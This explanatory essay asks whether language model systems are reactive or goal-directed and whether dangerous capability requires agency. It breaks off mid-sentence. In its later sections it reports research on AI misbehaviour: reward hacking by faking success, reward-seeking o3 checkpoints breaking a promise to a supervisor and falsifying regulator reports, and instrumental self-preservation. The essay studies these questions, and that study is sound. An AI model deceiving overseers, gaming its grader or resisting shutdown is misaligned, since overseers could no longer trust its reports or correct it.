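# Reactive and goal-directed behaviour in language model systems, and whether dangerous capability requires agency

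## What is the difference between responding and pursuing a goal?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. When run once, it answers a prompt and stops. Developers can also put the same model inside a larger program that gives it tools and calls it repeatedly, and the combination can work towards an outcome, such as a repaired piece of software or a booked flight. People usually call the first arrangement a chatbot and the second an AI agent. Much of the argument about severe risk from AI depends on how much that difference matters. If only systems that pursue goals can do the worst kinds of harm, developers could in principle avoid those harms by building very capable systems without goals. That approach will help much less if the capability itself is dangerous.

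Four programs could handle the request "get me to the airport" in different ways. A route planner compares the roads on its map and displays the fastest route. A chatbot writes a paragraph about trains, taxis and how early to leave. A chatbot with a booking tool tries to reserve a taxi, finds that the first firm has no cars, tries a second firm and reports the pick-up time. The fourth program does all of this and also keeps checking the flight. If the airline cancels it, the program rebooks the traveller and changes the taxi booking without anyone asking.

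### Two distinctions inside the word "reactive"

Calling the early programs on that list "reactive" and the later ones agents confuses whether a program waits for a prompt with whether it selects its outputs for the outcomes they lead to. The plain chatbot and the booking chatbot both sit idle until the traveller types something, but the booking chatbot tries another firm because the first attempt did not produce a taxi. The rebooking program also works towards an outcome, and it differs from the booking chatbot because it acts without waiting for a prompt.

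A reactive system gives a learned or fixed response to its current input and does not select that response for its later effects. A goal-directed system selects outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, and adjusts when circumstances change. Proactive behaviour means starting an activity without a fresh request. A system can be goal-directed without being proactive, and vice versa.

| | Gives a fixed or learned response | Selects outputs for their outcomes |
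|---|---|---|
| **Waits for a prompt** | AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure when a scientist enters its sequence | A chess engine, which waits its turn but picks moves that lead to a win |
| **Starts without a prompt** | A timer that switches on a lamp every evening | A robot vacuum cleaner that sets off to check for dust and runs until the floor is clean |

The vacuum cleaner and AlphaFold examples come from *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), which says that the vacuum cleaner has a modest claim to be an agent, but that people do not usually call AlphaFold one because it only predicts. The timer resembles an example in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (1998), a program that displays an icon when new email arrives. The program runs by itself all day, but the roadmap does not count it as an agent because it cannot act flexibly to meet an objective.

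"Prompt" is only a useful word here if it means a request from a user. If it meant anything a program responds to, the email would be a prompt for the email program, the cancellation would be a prompt for the rebooking program, and every system would have one.

A route planner that answers once and shuts down meets the first half of the definition of goal-directedness but not the second. It selects by outcome, since it compares routes by predicted arrival time, but it does not weigh how displaying a route will affect the traveller, and it never registers whether anyone reached the airport. A satellite navigation device that recalculates after a missed turn comes closer to meeting both halves. The proposal to build powerful AI only as a tool, which shows people plans and leaves them to act, depends heavily on cases like the route planner.

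Recent papers use "reactive" and "proactive" in conflicting ways. ReAct is a method in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action such as a search. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) classes agents built on ReAct as "fundamentally reactive" because they depend on explicit requests. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) argues similarly about programming agents, since a human developer formulates the task. But *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) classes similar planning, tool-using agents as proactive because they work out what to do without continuous prompting. The disagreement is about terminology, since the first two papers classify agents by who starts the task and the third by who works out the steps.

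Initiative can also be a fairly ordinary engineering feature. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes ProAct, a design that uses the idle time between a user's messages to predict what the user will need next and gather information for it. On a benchmark of 200 scenarios that its designers built, ProAct cut the number of conversational turns by 14.8 percent compared with systems that wait for the user. The scenarios contain predictable chains of needs, which suit the design, so the figure probably overstates its benefit. Even so, ProAct shows that a developer can add initiative to a system while the user continues to set its purpose.

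*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a stronger notion of proactive behaviour, in which the behaviour arises from the system's own needs, such as keeping its resources from running out. The paper compares this to a hungry person deciding whether to cook or go to a restaurant. This raises the question of whose goal the system is pursuing. The rebooking program takes the initiative, but on the traveller's behalf. As Chai and Railton point out, people still set the end goals of most AI agents, and the agents form only the sub-goals and plans.

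### Reactive and deliberative agents

The blur between pursuing goals and taking initiative goes back at least thirty years. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) defined an agent as having autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Reactivity meant perceiving the environment and responding in good time to changes in it. Pro-activeness meant that agents can "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative", which combines goals and initiative in one property. They wanted an agent to have both, so they did not use "reactive" as a criticism. In one of their imagined examples, which is close to the airport case, a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper, looks into travel without prompting, and presents the cheapest options but does not book them.

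At the time, "reactive" also named a way of building agents. The older approach was the deliberative agent, which contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and reasons over it to decide what to do. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, took a description of the world, a description of the desired state, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. It then looked for a sequence of actions by matching effects against the goal. For example, if the goal is to be at the airport, riding in a taxi achieves it but requires a taxi at the door, which phoning the taxi firm achieves. The method broke down on even moderately complex problems, and in the mid-1980s theoretical results by David Chapman suggested that refined versions would also be too slow for any setting with a time limit.

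Rodney Brooks, at MIT, instead built robots without a world model. The simplest version of this design is a list of condition-action rules, such as "if there is an obstacle ahead, turn". Brooks stacked simple behaviours in layers, and the most basic layers, such as avoiding obstacles, took precedence. His robots did no explicit reasoning but still managed tasks that would have been impressive in a system that reasoned.

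A reactive architecture can still be connected to goals. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, whose work Wooldridge and Jennings also survey, wrote a program that took a top-level goal and rules about how to achieve goals, and compiled them into a circuit. The circuit doesn't manipulate symbols or make plans. By the definitions above, it is reactive when it runs, and the selection for outcomes happened earlier, when the compiler chose the circuit's responses because they serve the goal.

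Trained neural networks raise the same difficulty. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a chess program can search explicitly through possible continuations, or a trained network can propose a move at once, with the planning implicit in what it has learned. Looking for a planner inside the machine is therefore a poor test of goal-directedness. Changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour still tends towards the same outcome is more informative, and researchers have tried to develop formal measures based on this test.

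### How a language model becomes a system that acts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the making of such systems in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, and training then begins with pre-training. For a language model this means showing it an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss

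L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the position adds about 0.7 to the loss. If it gave it 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to what happens in the world after someone reads the text. The product of this stage is a base model. Given "get me to the airport", a base model may well continue with the taxi driver's reply, because in novels that is what tends to follow.

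Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or a check on the result, such as whether a piece of code runs.

Reinforcement learning is the first stage of training that uses outcomes. In pre-training the text supplies the correct token at every position, but in reinforcement learning nobody specifies the correct tokens, and the score can depend on the result of a whole series of steps. Suppose a training task takes forty steps of searching and booking, and the model gets a point only if a valid ticket exists at the end. Training then strengthens whichever steps tended to come before a ticket. It is harder to say whether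 a model trained this way has a goal or just a large set of habits that used to score well.

The last ingredient is the scaffold, an ordinary program around the model. With the airport request it works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the request, instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model outputs text. If the text follows an agreed format, for example the name of the taxi-booking tool with an address and a time, the scaffold treats it as a tool call.
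3. The scaffold runs the call and receives a result, say "no cars available".
4. The scaffold adds the call and the result to the earlier text and sends the whole thing back to the model as a new prompt.
5. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

In the basic version of this loop, the model's weights don't change between calls. The model keeps no running memory of the task, so each call relies on the growing text, which starts with the request. Without the loop, the same model goes back to producing single responses, such as a paragraph about trains.

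Bengio and colleagues argue that even a model trained only to predict text can work in a goal-directed way inside such a scaffold. The input states the goal, and the model outputs what a person with that goal would probably have written next. If they are right, the whole system can be goal-directed even if the model inside it is not, so it matters whether a claim about "the AI" refers to the system or the model. The International AI Safety Report makes the same distinction, describing ChatGPT as a system that contains one or more models along with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

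### Three parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take and its means of affecting the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances.

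Their formulation of goal-directedness is more exact than the everyday one. A goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Their example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It has no preference if developers train it only to match the observed frequencies, but it does if they artificially give one class twice the weight of another. This formulation is less demanding than the definition given earlier, which also requires the system to adjust when circumstances change.

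A chess engine is strongly goal-directed, but its knowledge covers one game and its affordances, the actions available to it, are the legal moves. A plain chatbot has far more knowledge but can do little except produce text, though readers act on what they read. Without making the model more intelligent, a developer can widen the chatbot's affordances by giving it a booking tool, or make the system more goal-directed by running it in a loop with a standing request.

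Chai and Railton prefer a finer scheme with seven dimensions, including planning, learning from feedback and autonomy. Their scheme is better for describing animals and robots, but three parts are easier to keep track of in an argument about risk. The drawback is that initiative is not a separate part, so the booking chatbot and the rebooking program could be rated the same on all three.

Bengio and colleagues claim that losing control of an AI system requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together, so removing any one of them would be enough to prevent most kinds of loss of control. They propose to remove goal-directedness, restrict affordances and keep the intelligence.

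### Dangerous capability

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) did much to shape the term "dangerous capability". Its examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It lists nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its local environment and running further AI systems). Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. The assessor therefore takes bad intention as given and checks only whether the model has the ability. On this view, a dangerous capability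 is an ability that could cause or enable severe harm, whoever or whatever uses it.

Current usage mostly follows this, with one complication. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists autonomy as a potentially dangerous capability, alongside biological and cyber knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) includes agency itself among the properties it assesses. If agency counts as a dangerous capability, it is trivially true by definition that some dangerous capabilities require agency. We can avoid this problem by separating being able to do something from being disposed to do it, since a model may be able to carry out a forty-step plan but never begin one.

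Regulators now distinguish between a model's ability to do something, its disposition to do it and its opportunity to do it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for AI companies, sorts the sources of large-scale risk into model capabilities, model propensities, and affordances together with other features of the setting. It lists the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to deceive as a propensity, and it treats the ability to use tools as a capability but access to them as an affordance. The International AI Safety Report likewise says loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity.

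There is some evidence that two of the three, ability and disposition, are distinct in practice. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models choose harmful tools and compared the results with their standing on LMArena, a public ranking of general language ability. The correlation between general ability and safety was only about 0.10. Because the ranking does not measure knowledge of pathogens, the result supports only the conclusion that a model's general ability is a poor guide to its dispositions. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing misuse risk, makes the same distinction for hazardous knowledge. If a model knows dangerous facts but refuses to reveal them, a knowledge test overstates the risk. The refusal rate can also mislead, because it understates the risk from a model that refuses nearly every request but gives usable instructions on the few it answers.

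Position, meaning the tools and access a model has, matters just as much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a narrow ability can become consequential when it operates through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities can add up in the right workflow. For example, a model that can describe a software security flaw in a chat window can exploit it if given a command line and network access. But a person can also copy the description out of the chat window and exploit the flaw themselves, supplying both the disposition and the position. Shevlane and colleagues allow for this, noting that users can sometimes supply a missing capability too.

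### Three versions of the main question

"Does dangerous capability require agency?" can therefore mean three things.

**Must the model have goals to possess the capability?** Goals seem unnecessary for knowing how to make a weapon, since that knowledge is in texts and a predictor learns from texts. The answer is less clear for long-horizon planning. A model may become good at it only through training that rewards outcomes, and that training may also instil goals.

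A model doesn't need goals of its own for its capabilities to cause harm, because a person can supply the goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the non-agentic system they propose to design bioweapons or propaganda. A user could even turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

**Must the model have goals to cause harm that nobody intends?** A model without goals can cause such harm through error, as when a doctor follows its wrong answer about a dose. Shevlane and colleagues leave incompetent models out of their account, along with harms that depend mainly on wider social and economic forces. The dispute is about systems that keep working towards something their makers did not want and resist their makers' attempts to stop them. Bengio and colleagues claim that all three parts of agency are necessary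 in these cases.

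## Does a system trained to predict text have goals?

Pre-training does not optimise for the effects of a text in the world, yet a base model can write a convincing letter from a tenant determined to stop an eviction, with threats, concessions and a deadline. The letter is clearly written to achieve a goal, but researchers disagree about whether that goal belongs to the model, the imagined tenant or whoever asked for the letter.

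### Accounts of the text predictor

In the 2010s, writers on AI safety mostly argued about three designs. As Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes them, an agent pursues a goal without further human intervention, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, is none of these. Janus called the model a simulator, meaning a rule for continuing text, and called the characters whose actions it generates simulacra. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person running for a train. The person's wish to catch the train is not a property of the laws, and on this view a character's goals are likewise not a property of the model.

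If this is right, changing the character in the prompt should change the goals, and no particular aim should persist through every such change. For example, the goals should differ between the tenant's letter and the landlord's reply, although the same weights produce both.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave a related account in 2023, in which a chatbot plays a role. They illustrated it with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. Unless the chatbot has written an object down somewhere, it need not have settled on one. If the user returns to the same point and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that the model keeps many possible characters open at once and narrows them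 down as the conversation goes on. They did not find the role-play account especially reassuring, because a chatbot with an email account can send real emails while playing someone desperate to avoid being switched off.

Jacob Andreas, at MIT, argued in 2022 that language models are models of agents. People with many different beliefs and aims wrote the training text, and a model predicts a passage better if it can infer what sort of person wrote it. In a simple example from 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Setting the unit's value by hand made the network write positive or negative reviews. Researchers can test Andreas's account by checking whether a model represents the writer's aims and whether changing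 that representation changes the text. But a model could represent a writer's aims without having those aims itself.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak compared GPT to a forklift, which supplies strength while the driver decides what to lift. He based this partly on the share of computation that went into pre-training models such as GPT-3.5, which he put at 99.9 percent, with a light adapter added on top to make a useful chatbot. On this view, the part of an AI system that uses most of the computation is intelligence with no direction of its own, and people or other programs can direct it however they like. The comparison is weaker when nobody gives a direction. A forklift without a driver stays where it is, but a base model given half a page of unsigned text has to continue it as some writer would, and the training text determines who that writer is likely to be.

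Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training process. In behavioural cloning, a network can learn to steer a car by imitating recordings of human drivers. It is never rewarded for staying on the road, but it learns to correct the car when it drifts, because the drivers did. Gwern regards a text predictor as a similar clone of goal-seeking people, because text is largely a record of people trying to get things done. As part of a wider argument that people will turn tools into agents, he pointed out that someone connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020. If he is right, a base model run in a loop will pursue goals with some competence before any reinforcement learning.

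These accounts overlap a lot. On all of them, a model will produce goal-directed text when the prompt calls for it, so showing that a model can play a determined character is not evidence for one account over another. They differ most over what stays the same when the character changes. On the simulator and forklift accounts, very little does. If Gwern is right, traits that nearly all human writers share, such as trying again after a failure or preferring to stay alive, could show up in almost every character.

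### Planning one token at a time

A language model outputs one token at a time, but its computation can also prepare for later words. Some people overlook this when they call the whole dispute unnecessary because such a program cannot be working towards anything. To give a high probability to "an" instead of "a", a model must already favour a next word that starts with a vowel sound. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the network computes a large set of numbers at each position in the text, and computations at later positions can use them. The numbers at one position can therefore help predict a word ten positions later. Training encourages this because, when the model makes a poor prediction late in a sentence, the correction also adjusts the weights that produced the earlier numbers.

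Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for planning because rhyme constrains the last word of a line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can produce the rhyme. A model that improvises writes the line word by word and finds a rhyme when it reaches the end, while one that plans chooses the rhyme first and picks the earlier words to lead up to it.

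Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, completed a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers built a stand-in for parts of the network that reproduces its computations using features, units that each respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to which outputs. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

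An active feature might have no effect on the text, so Lindsey and colleagues changed the features and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "a powerful habit". When they put in the concept "green" instead, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. The second result is more telling because the model had to choose different words along the way to reach an ending the researchers had picked.

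*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) stresses that the method found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned in a form that the method cannot detect.

Later work on models that anyone can download has given mixed results. In *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers tested 23 of them, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They averaged a model's internal state over examples of one kind, subtracted the average for another kind, and added the difference to the model's state as it wrote. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, in both small and large models.

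*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found planning mainly in larger models. The researchers generated 1,200 couplets, cut off the second lines and let each model complete them. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state. If the model plans, a probe at the line break should do better than probes placed later in the line. It clearly did so only for the largest model in each of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families. For the smaller models, up to 8 billion parameters, the difference could have been zero.

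*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes what models do when they don't plan the rhyme. They begin the second line with little preparation. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active and lead the model to retrieve the sound to match from the end of the first line.

The strongest negative result comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), which repeated the Anthropic-style interventions on small open models, with 444 rhyme pairs and 8,640 composed lines. The interventions redirected the rhyme when made just before the model wrote it, but none made at the line break changed it. The paper suggests that planning may begin at some size between 2.6 billion parameters and that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it estimates is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models it tested. It also acknowledges that a plan could exist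 in a form its features miss.

This is hard to reconcile with the success of *What's the plan?* on models as small as 1 billion parameters. The two methods may change different things. An average difference between two sets of poems contains everything that distinguishes them, including the sound that ends the first line. An intervention that uses this difference may alter the model's record of what it has to rhyme with, and the model could then reach the new rhyme by improvising. That would not fully explain why the words before the rhyme also change, so the disagreement about small models remains unresolved.

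It is reasonable to conclude that large models sometimes choose a word in advance and write towards it. This is goal-directedness on a very small scale, because the target is only a few words ahead in the text and no longer matters once the line is finished. Finding this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku also doesn't show what prediction alone can produce, because that model was trained further, into an assistant, after it learned to predict text.

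### How reinforcement learning changes the picture

Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* explains how that further training can give a system goals. He wrote it after several incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, including a break-in in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

His account starts with imitation, on which he largely agrees with Gwern. People with goals wrote the training text, so the patterns a model learns from it carry those goals. Reinforcement learning then works on these patterns in three settings. In the first, the model learns to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers problems that have checkable answers. In the second, agentic training, it learns to complete tasks by using software tools and working with people. In the third, alignment training, it receives rewards for behaviour that human raters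 approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

In the airport example, suppose that the model checks in one attempt out of twenty whether its payment has gone through, because people in its training text sometimes do that. Those attempts end with a valid ticket more often, so agentic training makes checking more common. Over thousands of tasks, the model also learns to retry, compare options and work around obstacles. But if the program that scores the attempts looks only for a confirmation page, an attempt that fakes the page scores as well as one that buys the ticket, so training makes faking more common too.

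Rewards stop when training ends, but the weights stay as training left them, and Bengio says that the system goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming. He uses "seeking" to describe a mechanism, as when we say a plant seeks sunlight, and his argument does not depend on the system having experiences. Philosophers have long debated whether it is legitimate to explain a machine by the goals it seems to have, a practice usually discussed under Daniel Dennett's term, the intentional stance.

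This account implies two kinds of misbehaviour. A model that learns from raters' approval learns to flatter, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A capable goal-seeker may also try to stay in operation, learn about the world and gain control over it without being asked, because these are useful for almost any goal. Bengio adds that self-preservation is a pervasive theme in human writing, so imitating that writing may also lead a model to try to preserve itself.

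He concludes from this that we can predict a system's behaviour by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This assumes that training produced something like a search for good actions, which reward does not guarantee. The toy model in *Physics of RL* allows for an extreme case in which a model memorises a good action for every training environment and never represents reward at all. Such a model would score well in training but behave nothing like a rational goal-seeker in a new situation.

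It can also be unclear which goal the model has learned. In training, a valid ticket, a confirmation page and a high score nearly always occur together, so good behaviour doesn't show which of them the model pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right.

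### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, studied one candidate goal, which they call reward-seeking. A model that knows enough about its own training might work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, and aim for that instead of what its developers intended. Reward-hacking, by contrast, means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026) gives an example of each without the other in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that drove a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader and so was not reward-seeking. A model that decides against cheating on a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking, since it behaves as its designers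 hoped.

Because behaviour alone cannot reveal the second kind of model, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They instilled each new belief by training the model further on invented memos, news articles and style guides, since a model may recognise a belief stated in a prompt as a test. About 4,600 documents described each fictional preference, and none showed an AI system acting on it.

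They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain habit, such as a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and that another party prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of the habit when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate of the habit when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't).

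If the model learned only that the grader likes compact lists, it might conclude that users like them too and write them to please the users. Making the users' preferences conflict with the grader's removes that explanation.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that used reinforcement learning to increase capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of parties (drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law), three points of coding style and two opposite sets of beliefs. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs without the grader, so the model does not seem to have just become more responsive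 to instructions from anyone.

A second experiment tested the model's honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
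| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader. The checkpoints differed similarly on another task, which tempts the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents, so telling the model that graders reward finishing the task changed little. The rate changed a lot when the model was told that graders reward honesty. One would expect this if the late checkpoint already acted as though finishing was what counted.

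The method passed most of its checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or leadership, and the measurement usually identified whom each version was trained to please. However, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In a set of short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

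The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the results are not measurements of the o3 that the public used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may lack the tendency, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method needed a lot of adjustment and that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

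Even a clear positive result does not show whether a model seeks approval as an end or as a means, for example to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more broadly that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

### What varied training favours

If reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, it would be useful to know when. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on different reinforcement learning set-ups. An earlier, simpler model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

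A hypothetical example shows why this might be so. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. With 10 environments, each gets 1,000 attempts, which may be plenty for the system to learn the tricks that work there. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 10, so the system gets very little practice at a trick that helps in just one of them. But in all 10,000 attempts, however the developer divides them, it can practise working out how the grader will score its answer.

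*Physics of RL* models the conditions under which training increases reward-seeking. It divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Whichever approach scores better becomes more common, and the approach used more often also improves faster. In simulations, adding training environments increased reward-seeking if it gave an advantage on average and carried over to new environments at least as well as the task-specific skills did. Even a rare tendency to seek reward could become dominant if the training was varied enough.

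The model leaves out a good deal. For instance, it is built on the assumption that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't improve attempts that begin by thinking about the grader. Its author thinks this is probably unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore strengthen ordinary general skills as well as reward-seeking, and we can't predict from the theory alone how much of each a real training run will produce.

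When Barak compared language models to forklifts, he estimated that nearly all the computation in training went into prediction. That estimate described the models of 2023. Højmark and colleagues report that leading developers are now massively scaling up reinforcement learning, so more of a current model's behaviour may come from training that can give it goals.

### Where a goal can reside

People who say a language model has a goal may mean a goal in the prompt, a goal that belongs to a character, or a disposition fixed in the weights. Each kind would go away under different conditions.

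| Where the goal resides | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A user asks for a taxi to the airport | A different request |
| A simulated character | The model continues a novel as a taxi driver who wants a large tip | A different character |
| The weights | After training on booking tasks, the model tends to report success whether or not it has a booking | Further training |

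There is very strong evidence for goals that come from the prompt, since every coding or booking agent depends on them. The evidence for goals that belong to characters is nearly as strong, since anyone can prompt a model to write as a miser and then as a philanthropist without changing its weights.

Dispositions in the weights are harder to establish. A researcher has to hold the request and the character fixed and compare different weights, which is roughly what Højmark and colleagues did with their early and late checkpoints. Their results are good evidence that one training run gave the model a tendency to follow the grader, at least in short coding tasks. They don't show that the model pursues a single outcome in every setting, and Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can vary between kinds of task. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends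 talking about "cognitive patterns", a term that fits these results better than "goal" does. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. A model may contain many of them, and together they need not form one consistent aim.

It can also be hard to separate a character the model plays from the model's own dispositions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motivations mostly as the internal features that a model uses to simulate a persona, and training can reinforce those features. If training rewards the model whenever it plays a ruthlessly efficient assistant, it may come to play that character by default. Users who then meet the character in every conversation have little reason to care whether the ruthlessness belongs to the character or to the model.

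There is good evidence that a base model takes on goals from the prompt or the character, but little evidence that it has a goal that persists when both change. Reinforcement learning can add more lasting tendencies, and the o3 checkpoints are the clearest measured case so far.

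## How can goal-directedness be measured?

The o3 experiments could detect reward-seeking because the researchers were testing for one goal and could change what the model believed about it. A general measure has to work for any goal, and ideally for systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Most attempts start from the philosophical idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps us predict its behaviour.

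### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of nature to work out what the machine's circuits will do, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the observer follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine will run as designed. The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. But an opponent could still use the intentional stance, which means working out the best move given the rules and the aim of winning, and expecting the computer to play it.

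*True Believers* (1981) sets out the procedure. You treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. With the booking chatbot, you assume it wants a taxi and knows the first firm has no cars, so you predict it will try another firm.

For Dennett, any system that the strategy predicts reliably and in detail counts as having beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", as a 1988 summary of the theory puts it. His examples include thermostats, clams and even lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. In 1971 he wrote that a thing has beliefs and desires in this sense only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. In 1981 he called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although one that we can discern only by using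 the strategy. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and later attempts at measurement face the same tension.

### Why some goal fits any behaviour

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. We can make any system look like a perfect optimiser by choosing a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the actions the system took and 0 to everything else.

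*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) gives absurd examples of attributing goals to objects. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

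Finding some goal that fits a system's behaviour does not show that the system is goal-directed. A measure has to give a low score to goals that fit too easily, and two formal proposals do this in different ways. One compares the goal with a simpler explanation of the same behaviour. The other limits what the goal can be about and gives credit only for predicting the behaviour better than chance.

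### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

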